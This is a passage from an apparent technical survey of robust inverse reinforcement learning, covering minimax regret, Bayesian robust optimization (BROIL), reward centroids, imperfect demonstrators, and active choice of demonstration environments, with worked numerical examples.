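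The agent was wrong to avoid the right-hand zone. An expert who had practised with only that zone present earned more than 1,000 per episode. An agent that stays out of both zones earns about 500 in 500 steps, so it gave up about half of the available return. Adding the second expert's demonstrations led the agent to move further to the right.

### Caution based on a designed reward or on safe behaviour

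*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar caution when the evidence is a reward function written by a designer. The method treats this function as a proxy that led to good behaviour in the training environment but may be wrong elsewhere. It infers which true rewards are plausible, samples from them and plans for the worst case in the sample. If the designer never thought about lava because the training maps had none, the plausible rewards assign different values to lava, so the agent goes around it.

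Brown and colleagues use this behaviour as an example of excessive caution, since a robot would avoid a new patch of red flooring in case it was lava. Huang and colleagues make a narrower criticism. They suspect that the method is too pessimistic because it picks the worst reward separately for each step or trajectory, while their own method applies one reward to the whole task.

For example, a route might cross one red tile and one blue tile, where the agent knows that one colour carries a penalty of 1 and the other carries none, but not which is which. The route's total penalty is 1 either way. A planner that assumes the worst at each tile separately calculates a penalty of 2, so it would accept a detour with a penalty of 1.5, which is 0.5 worse in both cases.

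*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents CoCoRL, a method that is cautious about constraints. It assumes that several experts pursue different goals but respect the same unknown safety limits. If each limit caps a weighted sum of occupancies, any mixture of safe policies is also safe. The agent can then pursue a new, known reward as long as its behaviour stays within the convex hull of the demonstrations, the set of all their weighted averages.

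Suppose the demonstrated drives spend between 4 and 10 seconds in the oncoming lane and the true limit is 15. The agent never exceeds 10 seconds and gives up whatever reward it could have earned in the other 5. With a single demonstration, the hull is a single point, and the agent can only match it. In the running example's target environment, the agent can't do even that, because no policy there gets A for certain.

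### When the environment is uncertain

Some evidence that regret leads to bolder behaviour than return comes from problems with a known reward and an uncertain environment. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) trains an agent in mazes built by an opponent. An opponent that minimises the agent's return can wall off the goal, so the agent learns nothing. Regret in such a maze is zero because no policy can reach the goal, so an opponent that maximises regret has to build solvable mazes. Agents trained with an estimate of regret did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained against the return-minimising opponent. Under maximin return, an unsolvable maze makes every policy tie, as the all-zero reward does in the running example.

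*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares minimax regret with maximising the average return over environments. It considers cases where a wrong goal leads to the same behaviour as the intended one in most training environments. If the two goals lead to different behaviour in only one environment in 1,000, and the wrong goal has a regret of 1 there, the average regret is only 0.001, so training on the average may not correct the agent. Minimax regret minimises the largest regret, which is 1 in this example. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training was more robust to goal misgeneralisation, although it did not always find the minimax regret policy.

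These results support the general argument for regret. They do not measure how cautious an agent is when it knows the environment but not the reward.

### Trading average return against bad cases

BROIL allows the user to choose a level of caution. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, assign a probability to each reward instead of treating all feasible rewards alike. They usually get these probabilities from Bayesian IRL, which starts with a prior distribution over rewards and shifts it towards those that explain the demonstrations well. The result is the posterior distribution, from which BROIL takes a sample of rewards. It then maximises

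λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)].

Here R is the uncertain reward, and ψ is either the policy's return or its return minus the demonstrator's. E is the average over all sampled rewards. CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average over the worst 1 − α share of the distribution, which is the worst 5% at α = 0.95. The objective is the overall average alone at λ = 1 and CVaR alone at λ = 0.

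Suppose in the running example the reward is (1, 0, 1) with probability 0.8 and (1, 1, 0) with probability 0.2, and α = 0.8. Always playing z returns 0.8 on average but 0 in the worst fifth of cases. The mixture that plays x two times out of three returns 2/3 under both rewards. BROIL, applied to returns, chooses z if λ is above 5/6 and the mixture if λ is lower.

If the probability of (1, 1, 0) is only 0.02, BROIL plays z even at λ = 0. The worst fifth now consists mostly of cases where the reward is (1, 0, 1), and z does well in those. The agent earns nothing if the expert's reward is (1, 1, 0).

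A single linear program finds the best policy, because for a finite sample

CVaR_α[ψ] = max over σ of σ − E[max(σ − ψ, 0)]/(1 − α),

and both this expression and the average fit into a linear program over occupancy measures. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Using a finite sample avoids the hard search for the worst reward, but the result then covers only the rewards in the sample.

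One test of BROIL used a known prior over costs and no demonstrations. In it, a factory could replace machine parts or do nothing. Doing nothing had a low average cost but carried a small risk of a very high cost, which grew as the machine aged. The policy with the lowest average cost never replaced parts. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, BROIL's policy sometimes replaced parts in the second and third of four stages of ageing and always did in the last. Across the range of λ, BROIL did much better in the bad cases, with only a small loss in expected return.

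The other test shows how much the baseline matters. In the single demonstration, the demonstrator crossed white cells to an exit and avoided red ones, which didn't show how harmful the red cells were. At λ = 0 and α = 0.95, BROIL's policy took a shortcut through a red cell when BROIL used the plain return, but avoided red cells entirely when it subtracted the demonstrator's return.

The difference comes from rewards that penalise white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more. Every long route has a low return under these rewards, so they make up most of the worst cases when the planner optimises return alone, and they favour the shortcut. But they also lower the demonstrator's return, so they matter less once that return is subtracted. The worst cases are then rewards that penalise red cells heavily, since the demonstrator never entered one. With the same posterior and settings, the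 choice of baseline determined whether the agent crossed red cells.

Both versions of BROIL did better, on average and in the bad cases, than a maximum-entropy method and LPAL, which plans for the worst reward relative to the demonstrator. LPAL avoided red but tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals exactly, so it randomised a lot and did not always reach the exit quickly. The comparison favours BROIL because the researchers scored every method on the distribution BROIL optimised for. They also state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

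The original method requires known dynamics and a list of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements. Its method runs the current policy, scores each run under every sampled reward and finds the share of rewards under which the policy does worst. It then adjusts the policy in small steps, giving those rewards extra weight. This takes more computation than ordinary training but no additional runs. When demonstrations were ambiguous, the method outperformed imitation learning algorithms that settle on a single reward.

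### Averaging over the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli minimise the average regret over a bounded part of the feasible set. A policy's average regret is the average of J*(r) minus the average of J^π(r). The first average is the same for every policy, and the second equals the policy's return under the average reward, because returns are linear in the reward. Minimising average regret therefore only requires finding the average reward, called the reward centroid, and solving one ordinary planning problem with that reward.

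The result depends on how the planner weights the rewards. Even weighting all rewards in a cube equally can make some policies more likely than others before the expert has done anything, as the earlier example with two states showed. The same happens with noisy experts. With a single state, two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the feasible rewards for a maximum causal entropy expert with λ = 1, where λ is now the weight on randomness, form a line segment. The segment for an expert who chooses each action half the time is longer than the segment for one who chooses them with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, by a ratio of 2 to about 1.31. A uniform prior therefore favours the first expert for no good reason.

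Lazzati and Metelli's bounds on values and advantages remove this bias in the source environment, though it may return in the target.

With these bounds, the centroid has a simple form. For an optimal expert who never randomises, it is, up to rescaling and adding a constant:

- 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visits,
- 0 for every other action in those states, and
- 1/A for every action in unvisited states, where A is the number of actions.

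This follows from the explicit formula for feasible rewards. The state values V range equally far above and below zero, so they cancel in the average. All the penalties have the same range, so every unused action receives the same average penalty. In an unvisited state, each of the A actions could be the one the expert would choose, so they all receive the same average reward.

For noisy experts who visit every state, the centroid is log π(a|s) under the maximum causal entropy model and log(π(a|s)/max π(·|s)) under the Boltzmann model. In the running example, the centroid for an optimal expert is (1, 0, 0). It ranks policies in the same order as the uniform average (3/4, 3/8, 3/8), so the planner always plays x with either one.

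The centroid takes little data to estimate, because it does not depend on the dynamics. Let n be the number of states that a deterministic expert visits, and p the probability that a run includes the rarest of them. If each run is at least as long as the total number of states, then

log(n/δ)/p

runs are enough to recover the centroid exactly with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 50, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 70 runs. Noisy experts require many more, because the learner has to estimate how often they choose each action. The stated bound grows in proportion to 1/π_min, where π_min is a lower limit on the probability of any action, although combining the two steps of the proof gives 1/π_min².

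State values represent how good it is to be in each place, so averaging them out leaves the centroid with no information about where the expert was heading. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations illustrate this on a 10 × 10 grid. In the source, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The target reversed the arrow actions, so "right" moved the agent left. The policy planned with the centroid largely repeated the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited, and it closely resembled a policy designed to match the expert's occupancy measure.

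If the expert visits every state and the target has no additional constraints, the centroid makes the expert's original policy optimal whatever the new dynamics are. If the new dynamics reverse the controls, for example, an agent that presses the same buttons will move left even though the expert wanted to reach a place on the right. The simulations did not assign the expert a true reward, so they show how the method behaves but don't measure its regret. Planning with an arbitrary feasible reward produced behaviour that had little connection to the expert's, which suggests that averaging at least preserves some of what the expert did.

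### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

Brown and colleagues call worst-case methods overly conservative and warn that a self-driving car that attends only to unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy highway. The IRL methods they criticise mostly maximise the lowest return or compare the agent with the demonstrator. Under minimax regret, however, never merging would itself cause regret for any reward function that gives credit for arriving. Lazzati and Metelli call minimax regret potentially too conservative, but they do not measure how much return it gives up.

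The running example allows a direct comparison, again with all rewards in the pyramid equally likely:

| Policy | Chosen by | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | Averaging | 1/32 | 1/2 |
| x with 2/3, z with 1/3 | Minimax regret | 3/32 | 1/3 |
| Always z | Planning with (1, 0, 1) | 7/32 | 1 |

Minimax regret lowers the largest regret by a third but triples the average regret. If the agent served many experts whose rewards were spread evenly over the pyramid, always playing x would leave them better off overall.

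However, there is usually one expert with one reward. An average regret of 1/32 does not guarantee low regret for that reward, and an expert who values A and C but not B loses 1/2 when the agent always plays x. The demonstrations cannot show whether the weights are right, because the expert chooses A under every reward in the pyramid. Lazzati and Metelli use their prior as a mathematical tool and do not assume that the expert's reward was drawn from it, so the average regret is not a forecast of what the expert will lose.

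A planner with some confidence in the weights can choose a policy between those that averaging and minimax regret select. Playing x with probability 5/6 and z otherwise gives an average regret of 1/16 and a largest regret of 5/12, both halfway between the two methods' figures. The 5/12 bound holds as long as the feasible set contains the expert's reward, but the 1/16 average is only as reliable as the weights.

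## How can further information shrink the set?

In the running example, the planner has a worst-case regret of 1/3 after seeing one optimal expert choose A. More information can lower this regret. As in Lazzati and Metelli's framework, each demonstration or preference constrains the expert's reward, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all the constraints.

A new constraint cannot raise the worst-case loss, because the planner can keep its old policy, whose largest regret over the smaller set is no higher than before. Suppose the planner learns that the expert prefers C to B. The remaining rewards satisfy a ≥ c ≥ b, which excludes (1, 1, 0). Playing x half the time and z the other half now limits the regret to 1/4.

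Some feedback gives an equation instead of an inequality. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model of noisy choice, the difference between two returns determines how often a person prefers one option to the other. If the model and its noise level are right, a person who picks A over B 62% of the time has a − b ≈ 0.5. Together with the expert's choice of A, this equation lowers the worst-case regret to about 0.19.

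### When new information changes nothing

A new constraint shrinks the set only if some remaining reward violates it. Kim and colleagues show that adding a demonstrator who falls at most ε short of optimal shrinks the set exactly when ε is smaller than that demonstrator's largest shortfall under any reward in the current set. A second person who always chooses A has no shortfall under any reward in the pyramid, so watching this person removes no rewards. A person who always chooses B can fall short by up to 1, so any ε below 1 removes some rewards.

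However, a smaller set does not always give a better guarantee. If the planner learns that A is worth exactly 1, the pyramid shrinks to its square base, but the worst-case regret is still 1/3. The two rewards that produce this regret, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), both have a = 1, so they remain in the set. Further information can lower the worst-case regret only if it excludes at least one of them.

### Adding imperfect experts to an optimal one

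*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies demonstrations from one optimal expert and several weaker ones, as when a racing team can watch its test drivers and juniors as well as its professionals. The paper assumes a known limit ξ on how much return each weaker expert loses from any starting state.

The explicit formula for feasible rewards still applies, with its state values V and its penalties on actions that the optimal expert never takes. Each weaker expert limits these penalties, because the expected discounted sum of the penalties it incurs must not exceed ξ. If it always takes an action in some state, the penalty there is at most ξ, but if it takes the action only 10% of the time and visits the state once, the penalty can be as large as 10ξ.

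In the running example, suppose a second person always chooses B and loses at most 0.2. Then a − b ≤ 0.2, and the planner can limit its regret to 1/11 by playing x with probability 10/11 and z otherwise. If the second person instead always chooses C and loses at most 0.2, the planner can limit its regret to 1/7. The most useful additional experts do nearly as well as the optimal one but behave differently.

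Weaker experts provide no information about actions that nobody takes. They also leave V as free as before, apart from the bound on rewards. Shaping does not change any expert's shortfall, so adding more demonstrators in the same environment cannot remove this ambiguity.

Using the extra demonstrations also requires more data. Each query must return an action from every expert, and Poiani and colleagues prove that a learner with a generative model still needs at least as many queries as it would with a single expert. For a given limit on the penalties, the number of queries required in some problems also grows in proportion to 1/π_min, where π_min reflects how rarely the weaker experts take some of their actions. Uniform sampling achieves the best possible rate if no ξ exceeds π_min.

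### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues' 2026 paper drops the optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has a declared limit ε_k on its shortfall, and the joint set contains the rewards that respect all these limits. The linear program for a single expert, with its number v(s) for each state, needs only one change. With rewards that sum to 1 and occupancy measures d_k scaled to sum to 1, its equation becomes

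(1 − γ)v(s₀) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

The same v works for all demonstrators, because the best achievable return depends on the reward, not on the demonstrator. Each new demonstrator therefore adds just one linear inequality.

If earlier demonstrators visited Z state-action pairs and a share α of a new demonstrator's occupancy falls outside them, the set shrinks whenever the limit on the new demonstrator's loss is below α/Z. Dividing the total reward equally among the Z visited pairs gives a reward under which every earlier demonstrator is optimal but the new one loses α/Z, so a limit below α/Z rules that reward out. If Z = 20 and α = 0.3, a limit below 0.015 is enough. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a higher limit may also shrink the set.

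Kim and colleagues then ask how close the joint set comes to the set that an unseen optimal policy would give. They measure the gap by that policy's largest shortfall over the joint set. One bound depends on how closely the demonstrators resemble the optimal policy. For any weighted average of the demonstrators, the gap is at most

(summed difference between the average occupancy and the optimal one) + (average declared limit).

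Suppose A is optimal and one demonstrator, with a limit of 0.1, chooses A 90% of the time and C otherwise. The bound is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, while the actual gap is about 0.11.

The other bound is meant for demonstrators who are all far from optimal but cover the task well between them. For each reward r̃ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ, the theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reward r′ under which that policy is optimal and k's shortfall is within δ of its limit, ε_k. Changing the reward from r′ to r̃ must also increase the optimal policy's lead over k. The shortfall of k under r̃ then exceeds ε_k, so r̃ is not in the set. If these conditions hold for every such r̃, the gap is at most δ.

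No demonstrator can meet this condition if r̃ rewards only an action that the optimal policy never takes, because the optimal policy then earns nothing and cannot outperform anyone. The theorem therefore applies only if δ is at least the largest occupancy that any policy can give such an action. In the running example, that occupancy is 1, so δ must be at least 1, the largest possible shortfall. Demonstrators may still exclude these rewards in other ways. For example, a person who chooses B with a limit of 0.1 excludes (0, 0, 1), under which B loses 1. But the theorem does not show that the remaining set is small.

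### When a declared limit is too low

All these results assume that the declared limits are correct. If a limit is too low, the set may exclude the expert's reward. Suppose the optimal expert's reward is (1, 0, 0.8). A second person who always chooses B then loses 1, but the learner assumes a loss of at most 0.2. The planner calculates a worst-case regret of 0.09, while its actual regret is 0.27. Further demonstrations from the same people will not correct the error.

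Constant rewards satisfy every upper limit on a shortfall, so a mistaken limit never empties the set, and the learner can't detect the mistake that way. Suppose three people choose A, B and C, and the learner wrongly treats all three as optimal. Only rewards with a = b = c remain. The planner then calculates zero regret for every policy, including always playing y, which loses 0.8 under the expert's reward.

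Lower limits can expose such contradictions. Lazzati and colleagues allow a minimum shortfall, which excludes constant rewards. Kim and colleagues allow statements that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a certain amount, and these amounts add up along a chain. If the first demonstrator beats the second by at least 0.2 and the second beats the third by at least 0.3, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.5 under every remaining reward.

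When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and lowering them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. A worst-case planner's calculated regret should not guide these reductions, because it falls with each one, whether or not the reduction is justified. A limit that is too high only makes the planner more cautious than necessary.

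### Why fitting one reward can fail

Kim and colleagues compare the joint set with two methods that fit a single reward to all the data. One of them, the maximum-entropy method, chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. Suppose one nearly optimal person almost always chooses A, while two others always choose C and have a limit of 1, which excludes no rewards. If the method assumes the same moderate noise for all three, the reward it fits is about 0.7 higher for C than for A. If it assumes more noise for the weaker demonstrators, C can still get the higher reward, but only with more of those demonstrators. Adding such demonstrators never changes the joint set.

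The ranking method learns from statements about which demonstrator did better. In the counterexample, the optimal demonstrator chooses A, two others mostly choose B, and a fourth chooses C. The rankings correctly place the first three above the fourth, but the method gives all the reward to B because two of the three comparisons mainly concern B. Comparing the ranking method with the joint set is somewhat unfair, because the joint set uses the fact that the first demonstrator is optimal, while the rankings never compare that demonstrator with the two who prefer B.

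The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals as shortcuts. The learner saw 100 runs from each demonstrator and chose the reward in the joint set that best separated the demonstrators from a weak baseline policy. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
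|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Joint set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Joint set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are more interesting because no individual demonstrator ever becomes good at the task. But the experiment tested only one selected reward, and a worst-case planner would also need to know how bad the other rewards in the set are.

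In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five tool calls. Each of five demonstrators knew how to use only one tool. They tested whether the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The model did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five when trained with the method based on the joint set. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

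### Correcting an agent from task to task

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that works for the same person on many tasks. The total reward in each task is a known task reward plus the person's unknown reward, which stays the same across tasks. For a self-driving car, the task reward might be for parking and the person's reward for courtesy to other drivers.

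Changing the task reward can reveal how strong a preference is. Suppose the expert in the running example can earn a bonus of 0.3 for choosing C. If the expert still chooses A, then a ≥ c + 0.3, and the planner's worst-case regret falls from 1/3 to 1/6. If the expert switches to C, then a ≤ c + 0.3, and the regret falls to about 0.19.

An agent that can design the tasks can keep shrinking the set until it knows the reward almost exactly. Amin and colleagues describe an environment where the person can stay in any state or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. By adjusting the bonus in each state, the agent halves the range of possible rewards for every state with each demonstration. If rewards start between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine every state's reward to within 0.01, however many states there are. But each demonstration must show what the person would do from every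 state, and few real environments can be changed this freely.

If the agent cannot choose its tasks, it proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy whenever the proposal loses more than ε. The agent uses a version of the ellipsoid method and plans with the reward at the ellipsoid's centre. After a correction, the agent knows that the demonstrated policy beats its own under the person's reward, although it did not under the reward at the centre. This rules out half of the ellipsoid. With d unknown reward values, the number of corrections is at most

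2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,065 corrections, regardless of how many tasks there are or who selects them. It does not limit how large the loss from a wrong proposal can be. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) corrections.

In practice, a person is more likely to demonstrate a single trajectory than a full policy. Amin and colleagues have the person start from the state where the agent went wrong, since a fresh run might never reach it. The agent then collects several corrections before updating its ellipsoid, which adds a factor of about 1/ε² to the bound.

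Changing only the task reward leaves some ambiguity. If a change in the person's reward would affect every policy's return equally, no bonus can reveal it in that environment. Shaping is such a change, so resolving this ambiguity requires demonstrations under different dynamics.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

A learner that cannot change the dynamics can still choose where the expert starts. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) consider a noisy expert in one known environment and choose the starting state that should reveal the most about the mistakes in the learner's current policy. An earlier method chose the state where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. It could get stuck on a "jail" state where all actions were equally good, because the expert's actions there stayed unpredictable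 after any number of demonstrations. The newer method makes better use of the expert's time but does not remove the ambiguity from reward shaping.

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), the learner chooses the environment. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest average regret over a probability distribution of rewards. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this lowest average regret is highest. The value is close to zero in an environment where nothing can be achieved. If it is zero in every environment, the average reward leads to optimal policies in all of them.

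In the running example, with all rewards in the pyramid equally likely, the source scores 0 and the target scores 1/32. An environment that offers only B or C scores 1/8, so the rule would choose it. If the expert then picks B, x is the best action in the target under every remaining reward. If the expert picks C, the worst-case regret in the target is 1/4. If only performance in this target matters, it would be better to request a demonstration there and copy it.

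Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the rule on a maze with three goals and patches of lava. After two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, the learner had found all three goals and most of the lava. Demonstrations in a single maze revealed only the nearest goal. For larger tasks, they combined the rule with the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues. The table shows average returns in ten environments where the learner had never seen the expert, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert. Every method had 50 demonstrations.

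| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | Original environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer (simulated robot) | 69 | 53 | 44 |

For the robots, using several environments helped more consistently than choosing them carefully. Careful choice had a clear advantage only in the maze, since the Swimmer results varied widely between runs. In Swimmer, copying the expert did best, with a score of 130. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of planning problems grows with the square of the number of environments it selects.

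### A guarantee for active selection

Villin and colleagues provide the guarantee that earlier methods for selecting dynamics lacked. They assume a finite list of known environments, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an entropy-regularised expert whose noise level the learner knows. If the assumed noise level is wrong, the bound includes an extra error term that does not shrink with more data.

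The method measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to a small change in each direction of the reward. If the behaviour would not respond to a change in some direction, such as shaping, the learner cannot learn about that direction from that environment. The learner first cycles through all the environments until its estimate is reliable. It then repeatedly selects the environment that would add the most information about directions where it has little so far.

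After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the largest regret over the listed environments is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

d* · d_U/(nm).

Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the environments can reveal together, and d* is a related quantity that also reflects the noise in the demonstrations. The bound holds only if the initial phase takes up at most half the rounds and m is not too large. The number of environments affects only the initial phase. The corresponding bound for cycling throughout has the number of environments in place of d_U, so active selection has the better bound when there are more than d_U environments.

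Halving this bound takes twice as many rounds, whereas halving ε in the earlier bounds for the feasible set took four times as many samples. The difference arises because the noisy expert's behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, so a small error e in the reward adds only about e² to the regret.

For an environment outside the list, the bound also includes the error mentioned in the first section, which comes from reward directions that no listed environment reveals. Adding an environment that reveals some of these directions can reduce that error.

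In one experiment, the learner could choose from 100 random mazes. Active selection reached the same regret with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. That version of active selection skipped the initial phase, so the guarantee does not cover it. The full method caught up with it after about 60 demonstrations.

The learner often chose mazes with no reachable goal. A noisy expert wanders at random there, which shows that the ordinary squares are all worth the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule would tend to avoid such mazes, because regret in them is low.

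In Villin and colleagues' test on 1,000 unseen environments, described earlier, cycling through a mix of similar and dissimilar training environments gave a largest regret of about 0.20. The full method lowered this to 0.136, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule lowered it to 0.165. When all ten training environments differed strongly from one another, choosing among them carefully made little difference.

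### What each kind of information costs and removes

| Source of information | What it requires | What it can narrow down | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between trajectories | A judgement on each pair | The difference between their returns, including shaping if they start or end in different states | Rewards that affect both equally |
| Imperfect demonstrators | Demonstrations and a reliable limit on each shortfall | Penalties on the actions they take | Shaping, and actions nobody takes |
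| New starting states | Demonstrations from chosen states | The expert's behaviour in rarely visited states | Shaping |
| New task rewards | A demonstration for each task | The size of the penalties | Shaping |
| New dynamics | The ability to change the environment, and demonstrations in each version | Penalties and shaping | Directions that no available environment reveals |

The most useful kind of further information depends on how the target environment differs from the source. If the dynamics are the same but some actions are no longer available, the planner mainly needs to know how much worse the remaining actions are, which it can learn easily from imperfect demonstrators who take those actions. If the dynamics have changed, shaping may affect which policy is best, and the expert has to demonstrate in other environments or compare suitable trajectories. In either case, the planner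 can tell in advance whether the information could help by checking if any possible answer would exclude one of the rewards that currently determine its worst-case regret.
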